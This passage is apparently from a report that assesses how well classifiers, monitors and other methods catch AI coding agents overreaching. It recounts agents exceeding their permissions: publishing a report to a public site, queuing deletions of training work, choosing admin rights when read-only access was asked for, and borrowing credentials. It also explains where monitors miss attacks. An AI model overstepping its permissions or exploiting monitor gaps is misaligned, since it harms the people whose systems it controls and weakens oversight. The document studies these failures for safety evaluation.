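In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, is not permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

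The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving an action. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool output, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. Similarly, in the Mythos 5 record, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of that attack when it didn't have access to the model's reasoning. But without tool output, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made it up.

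Most of this overreach counts as misalignment under the narrow definition, but Anthropic reserves "a misaligned model" for one that pursues a goal of its own, which it says it doesn't currently see in practice. It calls an agent that borrows a credential to finish a task "overeager". The overnight agent would also count as overeager.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% makes a mistaken block likely during a long run, but this is tolerable because a block doesn't end the run. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, and the system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

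### Later evidence about automated approval

Anthropic has since reported three cases in which the classifier stopped Claude during real use inside the company. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, during a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors. In the third, it was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. The examples are persuasive, but Anthropic selected them and doesn't say how many similar actions the classifier missed.

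It also looked at user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the sessions. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. Users choose their approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial behaviour in automated sessions, their rate would be lower even if they were no safer.

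One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier works, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of a mistaken block.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding records. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret guards well against hindsight,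 and developers could do the same with real incidents. But these attacks were invented, and were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the system did far worse. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Automated approval let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Some forbidden actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions of the kind it reviews.

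This is consistent with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the stress test concentrated on borderline cases, while the 52 real cases were ones people had already spotted. An ordinary user's miss rate will depend on what proportion of the agent's violations are borderline, which nobody has published.

Both companies still recommend human approval for the most consequential actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice would help only if those users were much more careful than Anthropic's paid testers, who rejected just 13.6% of dangerous commands.

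### The evidence for each method

Outside reviewers have found gaps in monitoring coverage at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviewers of OpenAI's system had not verified the company's fixes when The Straits Times reported their findings in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

In the table, "none known" means that no independent check of that particular result has been found. The last five methods have no known test on real misalignment by agents.

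| Method | Kind of test | Result | Who measured it | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory monitor and other safeguards for the long-running model | Rerun of a small set of real failures | Caught considerably more; misses judged low in severity; no rates | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | Replay of the Hugging Face attack | Alert about 30 minutes after the escape and over 30 hours before the breach | OpenAI | None published |
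| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | Live detection in September | Flagged within 15 minutes | OpenAI | None known |
| Monitor for internal coding agents | Comparison with employees' reports | Found every reported incident | OpenAI | None known |
| Automated approval | 52 real overreaching actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | Missed 17%; 0.4% false alarms | Anthropic | None known for these figures |
| Automated approval | Invented attacks in real records | Misses fell from 12% to 7% | Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | Apollo's test was itself an outside check |
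| Monitor with and without the agent's reasoning | Replay of the Mythos 5 attack | Flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning, 50% without | Anthropic | None yet |
| Activation probes built to detect hacking | Replay of three Anthropic incidents | Flagged over 40% of turns in each, including permitted hacking | Anthropic | None known |
| Simulated deployment | Forecasts compared with real chat traffic | Right direction for 12 of 13 large changes | OpenAI | None known |
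| Restarting runs to find the decisive step | Real failures to fix bugs | 39% of restarted runs succeeded, against an estimated 26% | Shen and colleagues | None known |
| Running risk estimate (TRACES) | Synthetic records | Early warning in 35% to 62% of unsafe runs | Li and colleagues | None known |
| Rules that remember earlier steps | Invented violations | Caught 69 of 80, against 16 without memory | Hossain and colleagues | None known |
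| Training on approval (MONA) | Invented tasks | Prevented multi-step cheating | Farquhar and colleagues | Small follow-up by Heath on one task |
| Debate and task decomposition | No test on real agent failures | No result | Nobody | None |
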